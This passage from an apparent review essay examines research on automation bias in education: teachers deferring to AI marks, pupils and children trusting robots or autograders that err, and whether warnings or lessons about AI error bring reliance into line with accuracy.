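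The experiment also went beyond its registered plan. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 teachers in two groups and proposed to measure how close each teacher's mark came to the first marker's. The public part of the plan does not mention harsh and lenient marks. The change of measure matters little, because the distances from 5 and from 8 add up to 3 for any mark between them, so a larger gap means a mark closer to the first marker's. Running two separate tests roughly doubles the risk of a false positive, but the p-value for harsh marks is still only 0.006 when doubled.

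### Which teachers deferred more

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 0.463 among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.486 among those who rated their technological skills highly, and 0.533 among humanities teachers. The effect was indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and science and mathematics teachers.

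In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the teachers most likely to promote AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The evidence for this difference between teachers is much weaker than for the main result. Finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another does not show that the groups differ. When Goulas and colleagues compared the groups directly, some of the confidence intervals overlapped, including those for age, and they advise caution.

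They also compared teachers by gender, experience, time spent studying abroad, school location and usual leniency, and found no significant differences. With so many comparisons, a few groups may differ by chance. The groups defined by age, education and confidence with technology may also contain many of the same teachers, so those results may not be independent evidence.

### Why the AI label might matter

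After entering a mark, each teacher rated the first marker from −5 to +5 on ability, good intent, fairness and responsibility, and on whether the reasons for the mark were understandable. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through each one:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the change in the rating when the label is AI instead of colleague, and b is the change in the gap for each extra point of the rating. For harsh marks, the indirect effect through perceived ability was 0.218, nearly three-quarters of the total effect of 0.300. The indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143, just under half. The two add up to more than the total because the researchers analysed each rating separately, and teachers who rated a marker highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on others.

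Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent, so teachers corrected less of it. But the teachers rated the AI after marking the work, so their ratings may partly result from their deference, as in the drone simulation. The researchers also randomised only the label, so something they did not measure, such as how carefully a teacher read the checklist, could have affected both her rating and her mark.

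The reported ratings don't fit this explanation well either. According to the paper, teachers rated human markers as more able than AI even when the mark was harsh, so a should be negative. The indirect effect can then be positive only if b is also negative, meaning that teachers who thought the marker more able corrected more of the error, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Elsewhere the paper says the AI label raised perceived ability. Both descriptions can hold only if adjusting for teachers' characteristics reversed the difference in ratings. Perceived competence may still be the reason for the deference, but this analysis does not establish it.

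Teachers rated AI lower on all five qualities, and those with a lower opinion of the marker corrected more of the error in lenient marks. But the label had no detectable overall effect on how much teachers corrected these marks.

### Distrust and deference

The teachers' stated views of AI grading were fairly negative. On the same scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, but only 16% actively encouraged other teachers to adopt them. In written comments, several worried that software would grade without information about a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year.

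Megalokonomou told Dolan that the most surprising result was the gap between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved. The teachers reported trusting AI less than humans but relied on it more, though only when the mark was harsh. Monash University's headline describes this greater reliance as greater trust.

Because these are averages, the teachers who deferred to the AI may not be the ones who distrusted it. Willingness to let AI grade varied widely (standard deviation 3.18), so a good many teachers must have been in favour. They may account for most of the extra deference, which would fit the larger effect among teachers who were confident with technology.

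A larger experiment outside education did find a link between people's attitudes and their behaviour. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. About 1,230 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

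Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so people inclined to reject suggestions had an advantage. With a grader that is usually right, the same inclination could easily make their marks worse, so this finding doesn't mean that schools should choose sceptics to check automated marks.

### What the Greek experiment leaves out

The checklist in the Greek experiment made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment mostly tests whether teachers act on an obvious error, not whether they can find a hidden one. With an essay, which has no such checklist, teachers might defer to the machine more when they are unsure of the right mark, as people did in the drone simulation, or they might trust their own judgement more because the mark is open to interpretation.

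Each teacher marked only one script, so they had no chance to learn how the AI tended to mark. They had no time limit, and no real pupil's result was at stake. The teachers were all in Greece, and they were older than Greek teachers in general (49 on average, compared with 40) and more highly educated (8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2%). If the subgroup results are real, the age difference would make the measured effect smaller than the effect among Greek teachers as a whole, and the education difference would make it larger.

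Because the suggested mark was always wrong, the experiment also could not measure under-reliance.

### Tutors who overrode correct judgements

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people, recruited online, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Under the guidelines the participants had studied, effective praise is specific and credits the pupil's effort, so "good job" isn't enough. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers in advance. Each participant judged 20 tutor responses without AI and further sets of 20 with verdicts from GPT-4. The researchers chose the responses so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

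These were the results when participants saw only the AI's verdict, without an explanation:

| | Tutors | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Over-reliance | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Under-reliance | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Both groups would have scored 80% if they had accepted every verdict. In 100 judgements, the tutors would correct 6.8 of the AI's 20 mistakes but reject 16.5 of its 80 correct verdicts. The other participants would correct only 4.9 mistakes, but they would reject just 10.7 correct verdicts and so finish with more right answers than the tutors.

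The AI did not cause most of the errors behind these high over-reliance rates. Without AI, the tutors were wrong on 51.6% of the cases that the AI got wrong, and the other participants on 53.6%. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised these error rates by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the others. The usual definition of over-reliance includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, so a study needs a group without AI to show how much harm the AI's errors do.

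The tutors may also have lacked expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than people who had never trained as tutors. A person who called every response effective praise would have been right 65% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people with some training override a machine that is more accurate than they are. An experienced examiner who is more accurate than the software might gain from overriding it just as often.

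When the AI also gave written reasons, participants accepted more of its verdicts, both right and wrong. A convincing reason can evidently make a wrong verdict harder to reject. Participants' accuracy did not clearly improve, and the tutors' average time per judgement rose from about 6 seconds to about 10.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks from their own field. Of the nine, five relied on online workers with no stake in the task, and those that gave experts familiar work found much weaker bias. The thirteen studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the modest effect of the AI label on Greek teachers fits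 this pattern.

### The effort of changing a mark

Teachers in the Greek experiment had to type a mark whether or not they agreed with the 5. Grading software can make agreeing much easier than correcting. It may let a teacher approve a mark with one click, while correcting it means choosing a new mark and perhaps rewriting the comment.

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work. Some participants only had to say whether the AI's figure was correct. Others also had to enter the right value whenever they said it was wrong. Those who had to enter a value missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

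The effect on a set of marks would depend on how often the grader is right. Suppose the extra work raises the share of wrong suggestions that people accept by m and lowers the share of right suggestions that they reject by f. In Beck and colleagues' task, with three right suggestions and four wrong ones, the change in the number of correct answers is

3f − 4m

Accuracy did not fall, so f must have been at least 4m/3. With a grader that gets 90 marks in 100 right, the number of right final marks would change by 90f − 10m, which is at least 110m. Making corrections take more work could therefore increase the number of right marks, even though more of the grader's ten errors would reach pupils. This assumes that people would respond to the extra work in the same way with a more accurate grader, which nobody has tested.

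People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Teachers may similarly find it easier to spot a total that doesn't add up, which is closer to what the Greek checklist tested, than a mark that misapplies the rubric.

Half of the participants began with three wrong suggestions and half with three right ones, but this made no clear difference to how they treated the next seven. Those who began with wrong suggestions may not have noticed all three errors, so the result does not show that people ignore failures they have recognised. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either, though it was only £0.75.

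### Marking in a hurry

An experiment on pathologists gives some idea of how time pressure might affect teachers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, the specialists judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. The task resembles marking because the answer is a number from 0 to 100 and there is a threshold much like a pass mark, in this case the 25% minimum for one kind of genetic test.

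The researchers counted automation bias when a specialist was on the right side of the threshold working alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The AI's errors must have misled specialists at a higher rate than this, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

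In another 29 cases, specialists moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side with the AI's help. By this count, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, although it made the specialists' estimates more accurate on average.

The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. It occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without. But the specialists did move further towards the AI's estimates. The researchers measured this as

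reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the person's independent estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the final one. If a teacher would have given an essay 60, the software suggests 70 and she settles on 65, her reliance is 0.5. The specialists' average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

In the cases of automation bias, the average error was about 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is stronger. The researchers also note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. A teacher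 with 90 essays to return by Monday faces similar pressure, but she can save time by leaving some unread, which this experiment did not allow for.

### Two trials without published results

Goulas and Megalokonomou have registered two further trials that could fill some of these gaps. Both planned end dates have passed, but they do not appear to have published results from either trial as of early October 2026.

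Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers to grade several short pieces of work. Some would see no suggested mark, some an AI's mark, and some the AI's mark with details of the task and a one-sentence reason. Because the AI would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, the trial could measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance. It could also show whether reasons help teachers tell good marks from bad ones or make them accept more of both, as Chen and colleagues found with tutors.

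The teachers who see no suggested mark would provide the comparison missing from the Greek experiment. If they gave an average of 7 to work with a fair mark of 8, one point of the gap would be due to their own standards, not the machine. But no teacher in this trial would see a mark labelled as a colleague's, so the trial could not separate automation bias from anchoring.

*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would each mark one real handwritten script with a randomly chosen pupil's name on it. A thousand would work without AI, a thousand could use an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand could use an assistant trained to give either fair or harsh guidance. If teachers mark the same work differently under different names, the trial could show whether AI reduces or increases the difference. Monash University's statement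 on the Greek experiment still describes this as a question for future projects.

The trial could also show how far a harsh assistant lowers marks when teachers can discuss the work with it instead of just seeing a number. It has no lenient assistant, so it can't test whether teachers resist generous advice more than harsh advice. If AI turned out to make no difference, the researchers would need to check how many teachers had used it. They could detect a change in the gap in marks between names only if the change were fairly large, since it is harder to measure than the gap itself.

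## Do pupils notice when a robot or a grader is wrong?

Pupils can often catch a machine's mistake about something they already know, but they are much worse at catching mistakes about what they are still learning, which most lessons and marked work cover. A teacher who reviews an automated mark has usually mastered the subject, and the teachers in the Greek experiment also had a checklist of which parts were correct. A pupil usually has only her own answer to check the mark against, and that answer may be wrong.

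Deferring to a robot tutor is often sensible for a pupil. If she gets 60% of a certain kind of true-or-false question right and the robot gets 90% right, the same calculation as for the drone simulation shows that she will be right in only about one in seven of their disagreements. If she always defers, she will learn something false in that one case, but general suspicion of the robot won't help her much unless she can tell which case it is.

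### How children choose whom to believe

Psychologists have a standard procedure for testing selective trust, children's habit of learning from informants who have been right. Two informants first name objects the child knows, one correctly and the other incorrectly, such as by calling a ball a shoe. The experimenter may then ask which informant made mistakes, to check that the child noticed. Next, the informants give different made-up names to an object the child has never seen, and the child says which name she thinks is right. Over several such objects, a child with no preference would side with the accurate informant about half the time.

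Children judge robots by their accuracy, much as they judge people. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, Li and Yow (2024) had 120 children in Singapore, aged three to five, watch either a robot or an adult name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The children accepted new names from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate adult. The older children distrusted an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate adult to a similar degree, while the younger ones trusted the inaccurate adult more than the inaccurate robot.

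In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann and colleagues (2023) had children choose between a robot that had been right and a person who had been wrong. Five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, but three-year-olds showed no clear preference. Very young children may favour people in general, which would partly offset the effect of the person's mistakes.

There is less evidence on older children and on more realistic errors. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower et al., 2021) found only 20 suitable studies. Many were too small to detect modest effects, and researchers measured trust in many different ways. The meta-analysis found tentative evidence that children trust a robot's competence less when the robot is more human-like.

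Selective trust protects children only when they can recognise an informant's mistakes. A three-year-old can tell that a robot is wrong to call a ball a shoe, but a nine-year-old learning about fractions may not notice when it adds them wrongly. Suppose a robot tutor makes 20 statements in a lesson, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the child knows enough to check 30% of them. On average she will hear two false statements, but she has only a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of catching at least one. That chance is lower if the robot makes most of its errors on harder material, which she is less able to check.

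When a child has no record of a robot's accuracy, she may go by what adults have told her about it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested this with 6- to 9-year-olds in the United States. They showed children pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour. They said the "Mind" robot could figure things out, remember and make choices; the "Heart" robot could feel happy or sad and tell nice from mean; and the "Body" robot could feel hungry, tired or sick. In the main test, 48 children heard pairs of these robots give different names to unfamiliar objects, such as "modi" and "toma", and chose which name to believe. Each child made nine choices.

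Children younger than about seven and a half chose between the Mind and Heart robots roughly at random. Older children believed the Mind robot more often than chance, in at least 63% of choices, and the preference grew with age. Children began to prefer the Mind robot to the Body robot at about eight and a half. Children of all ages treated the Heart and Body robots as equally believable. Another 48 children chose which robot's generosity to copy when giving things to children in need. They did not favour Mind over Heart, so the older children seem to have thought that a good memory matters for facts but not particularly for kindness.

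In a separate study, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi asked 96 children how much they would like to learn from each robot, on a scale from 0 to 3. The Mind robot averaged 2.02, and a robot with no human-like abilities averaged 0.99. Older children were less interested in learning from robots of any kind.

The names in these studies were invented, so no robot could be right or wrong about them. The studies can't show whether a child would stop trusting the Mind robot after catching it in a mistake. In the naming test, the researchers also didn't tell the children what each robot couldn't do or check that they had understood the descriptions. Still, a sentence or two from an adult changed whom the older children believed. A school that introduces its robot as clever may raise pupils' trust in it before it has answered any questions.

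### Children who could see the right answer

A child who recognises a mistake may still repeat it. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested this with a task that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. The participant sees one line next to three others and says which of the three is the same length. The answer is obvious, but several other people answer first, and on two-thirds of the trials the experimenter has told them all to give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group on about a third of those trials.

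Vollmer and colleagues ran the task, which the experimenter called an "eye test", with 43 children aged seven to nine in an empty classroom at a primary school in Plymouth. Twenty-one children worked alone, and 22 sat at a table with three Nao robots. The robots answered aloud, one after another, and the child answered last. After speaking, a robot sometimes looked at the child for a second and a half to add a little pressure. The robots gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials.

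On the 12 trials where the robots were wrong, children with the robots were right about 75% of the time, compared with about 87% for children who worked alone. The robots did not lower accuracy on the six trials where they were right, so they had not simply distracted the children. On the 12 trials, 74% of the wrong answers from children with the robots matched the robots' answers. About half would have matched by chance if the two wrong lines had been equally tempting.

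The 74% is the share of the children's wrong answers that matched the robots' answer, not the share of children who followed the robots or the share of trials on which they did. The published test result fits 48 matching answers among 65 wrong ones, out of 264 answers in all (22 children × 12 trials), so children gave the robots' wrong answer on about 18% of the trials. Some of these would have been ordinary slips. At the error rate of the children who worked alone, 264 answers would include about 34 wrong ones, and 17 of those would match the robots by chance. Subtracting these 17 from the 48 leaves about 31 wrong answers that the robots probably caused, or about 12% of all answers.

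Vollmer and colleagues gave the same task to 60 adults. Twenty worked alone, 20 sat with three people instructed to answer wrongly, and 20 sat with the three robots. Only the people lowered the participants' accuracy. Calculated the same way as for the children, adults gave the human group's wrong answer on about 12% of trials. Children conformed to robots a little more often than adults conformed to people, and both conformed much less than Asch's participants had.

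The evidence from the children is weaker than it looks. The statistical analysis appears to treat each child's 12 answers as independent, although a few compliant children could have given many of the 48 matching answers. The experiment also had no group of children who sat with other children instead of robots, because it is hard to get several seven-year-olds to act convincingly. It therefore cannot show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do.

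It is also unclear what the children believed. Most could evidently see which line was right, since those who worked alone seldom missed it. A child who repeated the robots' answer may have doubted what she saw, or she may have noticed the mistake and not wanted to stand out. Vollmer and colleagues also suggest that children may have attributed some of the adult's authority to the robots, because the adult brought them in and treated them as fellow participants.

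A single robot tutor has no unanimous group behind it, so it would probably put less pressure on a child to fit in. Psychologists call going along with others to fit in normative influence, and distinguish it from informational influence, where a person takes others' answers as evidence. The line task is designed to measure normative influence, which depends heavily on the group. In Asch's work, conformity dropped sharply if even one member of the group disagreed with the rest, and people who wrote their answers privately conformed less.

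A tutor may have much more informational influence, though. The children had no reason to think the robots at the table knew more about lines than they did, but children expect a tutor to know more than they do, and they often can't see the answer for themselves. So I think the experiment is decent evidence that some children will say something false because robots have said it, but we can't use it to estimate how often a child would accept a tutor's mistake about fractions. A test closer to tutoring would use one robot, school questions and private answers.

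### A robot that argued for wrong answers

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, used a setup closer to ordinary tutoring. Forty Swedish high-school students, about 18 years old on average, worked one to one with Furhat, a robot head with an animated human face. Each student answered eight true-or-false questions on electric circuit theory already covered in class.

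For each question, the student silently chose an answer on a screen. The robot then asked what she had chosen, told her its own answer and gave four arguments for it. She then answered the question again. The robot argued for the right answer on six questions and for the wrong one on two. For one of the wrong answers, it argued that a pair of bulbs wired in parallel would outshine a single bulb because their combined resistance was lower, and cited Ohm's law. Nobody told the students which answers were correct.

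The published counts give this picture:

| | Robot right (240 answers) | Robot wrong (80 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Student agreed from the start | 146 | 35 |
| Student disagreed, then switched | 83 | 34 |
| Student disagreed and held out | 11 | 11 |
| Students right at first | 61% | 56% |
| Students right at the end | 95% | 14% |

When the robot was wrong and the student had started with the right answer, she gave it up in 34 of 45 cases (76%). All 35 answers that started wrong stayed wrong, even after the student heard four faulty arguments for them. The over-reliance rate was therefore 86% (69 of 80), while the under-reliance rate was about 5% (11 of 240).

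Across all eight questions, the robot raised the students' accuracy from 60% to 75%. They would have scored the same by copying the robot every time, because they kept a wrong answer when the robot was right as many times as they kept a correct answer when it was wrong.

Only 56% of students' first answers were right on the two questions where the robot was wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although these questions were meant to be the easiest. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that students should have found the robot's arguments strange, but many of those who gave up a right answer had probably guessed it. When asked afterwards how certain they had been before the robot convinced them, students on average chose the middle of the scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence about students who are unsure of the material than about students who know it and are still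 persuaded by a robot to change their answer.

Students refused to go along with the robot in 24% of disagreements when it was wrong and 12% when it was right. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 22 refusals in all, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The robot's wrong answers also came on easier questions, where students might have been more likely to refuse anyway.

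The researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed on four of the questions. The certain version spoke a little faster, smiled openly and said things like "I'm convinced", while the uncertain version paused, tilted its head and said it might be wrong. Students who at first disagreed with the robot switched to its answer in 17 of 18 cases (94%) when it seemed certain, 19 of 23 (83%) when it was neutral and 10 of 14 (71%) when it seemed uncertain. The researchers' model, which adjusts for ability and difficulty, gives p = 0.001 for the difference between certain and uncertain. An exact test on the raw counts gives about 0.14, so the result depends a good deal on the model.

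The robot was right on all four of those questions, so its hesitation could only put students off correct answers. It always spoke neutrally on the two questions where it was wrong, so the experiment did not test whether a hesitant robot would do less harm when it is mistaken.

Students' ability did not predict how often they switched answers, and the robot's certainty on earlier questions had no clear effect on later ones. Students who kept their own answer at their first disagreement with the robot switched less often afterwards (58% of the time, compared with 94% for the rest). González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that resisting once may have made these students see the robot as less reliable. It is equally possible that some students are more stubborn than others.

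Students who used language models more than average went along with the robot's wrong answers more often (p = 0.038). But the researchers compared more than 20 characteristics, so one or two such results would be likely by chance. It is too early to conclude that experience with chatbots makes students more likely to accept a robot's mistakes.

After the session, students rated on a five-point scale how often the robot had been right. Their average rating was equivalent to about 78%, close to the true figure of 75%. The scale is a crude measure, but the result suggests that students can judge a machine's overall accuracy fairly well and still not know which of its answers to reject.

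The experiment had no group that read the same arguments on paper or heard them from a person. Just as many students might have believed a plausible but faulty explanation in a textbook, so the robot itself may not have been what persuaded the students.

This robot also did not mark the students' work, although it did tell them that it had reached a different answer. No published experiment seems to have tested whether pupils notice when a physical robot marks their own work wrongly. A robot's body and voice might make its marks harder to dispute, or might make it easier for pupils to ask for an explanation. For now, the evidence on wrong marks comes from studies of grading software.

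### Wrong answers marked right, and right answers marked wrong

A grader that only marks answers right or wrong can mark a right answer wrong, which pupils tend to notice and resent, or mark a wrong answer right, which they have little reason to question. Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, compared the effects of these errors on learning at the University of Illinois in 2021. Students in an introductory programming course had to describe in plain English what a short piece of Python code does. The course's automated grader was about 87% accurate, roughly as good as the teaching assistants. It always showed a few model answers with its mark, so students could check the mark if they read them.

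The participants first answered practice questions and saw the grader's feedback. To produce enough errors, the researchers had the grader mark two questions right and two wrong whatever the student wrote, and told the students about this only at the end. The students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions, with "<" changed to ">", for example. Some took part alone through an online survey, which usually took about 23 minutes. Others took part in a video interview of about 80 minutes and explained what they made of the feedback. The analysis covered 36 survey participants and 29 interviewees.

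A statistical model estimated each student's chance of getting the altered question right:

| Practice answer and mark | Interview | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong, marked right | 29% | 16% |
| Right, marked right | 67% | 67% |
| Right, marked wrong | 62% | 36% |

When the grader marked a wrong answer right, only 37% of students in the interviews and 20% in the survey realised that they had made a mistake, whereas about three-quarters accepted that their answer was wrong when the grader marked it wrong. Marking wrong answers right harmed learning in both the interviews and the survey, and in the survey it more than halved the chance of later success.

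Part of the reason is that students in the survey spent only a few seconds on the feedback, and less when the grader had told them they were right. One interviewee said that without the model answers she would have thought, "Okay, sweet, I'm right." But even among students who spent the same time on the feedback, those whose wrong answers had been marked right were less likely to see their mistake. Many compared their answer with the model answers and decided the two were "similar", though they differed in meaning. When students got the altered question wrong after a wrong answer had been marked right, they had repeated the mistake or added to it 60% of the time.

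Stronger students were slightly worse at noticing when the grader had wrongly approved their answer. In the survey, those who expected an A noticed about 18% of the time, compared with 28% for those who expected a lower grade. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their answers. Their chance of later success also fell further, from 45% to 19%, while the others' fell from 24% to 11%, though in both groups it fell by a little more than half.

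Right answers marked wrong had a less consistent effect. Interviewees did almost as well afterwards as students whose right answers had been marked right, while students in the survey did much worse. The marks mostly harmed students' wording. In 22 of the 23 cases in which a student went from a right answer to a wrong one after such a mark, the student still showed a correct understanding of the code. One student who understood the code concluded from the grader's mark that he didn't need to mention which list it worked on, left it out the next time and lost the point for being vague.

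Li and colleagues think the interviewees were protected because they had to explain why their answer was right or wrong. That's plausible, but students chose their format, and the survey contained only 19 cases of a right answer marked wrong. The researchers also could not randomly assign who wrote a wrong answer, so they had to adjust statistically for differences such as grades and confidence.

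The participants were university students, about two-thirds of whom expected an A. The grader was a simple program that gave each word and pair of words a weight. Younger pupils might check even less. An LLM grader would add a written comment, which could expose a wrong mark by contradicting it or make it more convincing by agreeing with it.

### Which errors students complain about

*Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, an earlier study of the same course, shows that students see the two kinds of error differently. Hsu, Li and colleagues surveyed or interviewed about 70 students in 2020, when the grader counted towards their final grades. It marked 10% of right answers wrong and 15% of wrong answers right. If a class wrote 1,000 answers and 600 were right, the grader would mark 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, so the two errors would be equally common.

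Students overestimated how often the grader marked right answers wrong, and often hadn't considered that it might mark wrong answers right. In the later study, participants guessed on average that it marked roughly a third of right answers wrong. When interviewers told students in 2020 that it also marked some wrong answers right, several could not think of a reason why it would, though many thought such errors were unfair and bad for learning. Students can therefore be suspicious of harsh marks but trust favourable ones too much, and this difference would not show up in answers to a single question about how much they trust the grader.

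Students who thought the grader marked more correct answers wrong were less likely to call it fair. When a student's estimate of this error rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of considering the grader fair were about 30% lower, and the odds of being satisfied with it in exams were about a third lower. These are correlations, so a student may think the grader makes many mistakes because she already dislikes it. Hsu and colleagues also chose a lenient threshold that would allow about a fifth of their significant findings to be false.

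More than three-quarters of the students believed that the grader looked for keywords. They were partly right, but the grader also counted some words against an answer and considered pairs of words. A student who believed it only looked for keywords might add every relevant term she could think of, and some of those terms could count against her. The grader sometimes rejected correct answers such as "returns whether x is odd or even" because it treated "odd" and "even" as conflicting. A student who lost a point this way might wrongly conclude that she had misunderstood the code.

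The instructor had set the grader to err leniently because he thought marking right answers wrong did more harm than marking wrong answers right. The later results suggest that this was a poor choice for homework, where the mark matters less than what the student learns from it. It was easier to defend in exams, where a wrongly lost point can lower a grade. Course staff rechecked every exam answer the grader had marked wrong, whether or not the student appealed. They also checked answers it had marked right, to measure its error rate, but never took back points given by mistake.

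## What brings reliance into line with accuracy?

A remedy for over-reliance has to help people tell right marks from wrong ones, or it will only replace over-reliance with under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that definition, a teacher who accepts every mark from a very accurate automated grader gets mostly accurate marks but is not relying on the grader appropriately.

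Suppose a teacher corrects every wrong mark she rejects. If the grader gets 90 marks in 100 right, a remedy will leave her with more right marks only if it lowers over-reliance by more than nine percentage points for every point it raises under-reliance. If half the marks were wrong, a fall of just over one point would be enough. Many experiments give people far more wrong advice than a good grader would, so a remedy can look successful in an experiment and still make a teacher's marks less accurate.

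### Warnings and lessons

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments in which adults played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Participants judged whether a patient was ill from the more common cell colour, dark or light, in a tissue sample. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples. It mislabelled ten, all of the same kind, with a 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had adopted its mistake.

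This is how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
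| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging. In the first, students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read nothing, although the difference was clear only in the second half of the AI's 60 samples. The experiment found no significant difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct", though Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. In the second experiment, a general warning cut errors by nearly half.

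In the third experiment, the same warning made no significant difference to participants' errors, either with the AI or afterwards. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence, because unwarned participants later made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. That doesn't show that the warned and unwarned participants differed from each other. Simply pooling the second and third experiments gives an error rate with the AI on of about 24% for warned participants and 32% for unwarned ones, so the warning may have a modest benefit.

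The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct labels, but they had little reason to in this task, because anyone who doubted the AI could look at the cells. People working alone misclassified only 4% of the samples that misled the others.

Pupils who read a warning about ChatGPT started rejecting its right answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly divided 36 final-year pupils in Estonian high schools into two groups. One group spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. The other group read only a short general introduction. Each pupil then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution. Pupils who rejected a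 solution chose from four other answers.

Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% (p = 0.025). If the same changes occurred with a machine that got 90 of 100 answers right, pupils would reject about one more of its wrong answers and 16 more of its right ones.

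The trial was too small to rule out that such lessons reduce over-reliance. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, which includes a fall as large as the one in Vicente and Matute's second experiment. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, so the remaining pupils in that group may have been more careful than the control group to begin with.

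The two sets of results may differ because the pupils were much less able to check the machine. When they rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong solutions, they found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A warning can make such pupils more suspicious without helping them identify which solutions are wrong. The adults, by contrast, could see the evidence in the tissue samples. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the warning hardly worked in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where the samples were just as easy to judge.

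Puppart and Aru considered whether their text had failed to teach anything. Its readers said they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they reported no clear gain in knowledge of its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones, so slowing pupils down might not help either. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a similar text, a five-minute lesson, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students.

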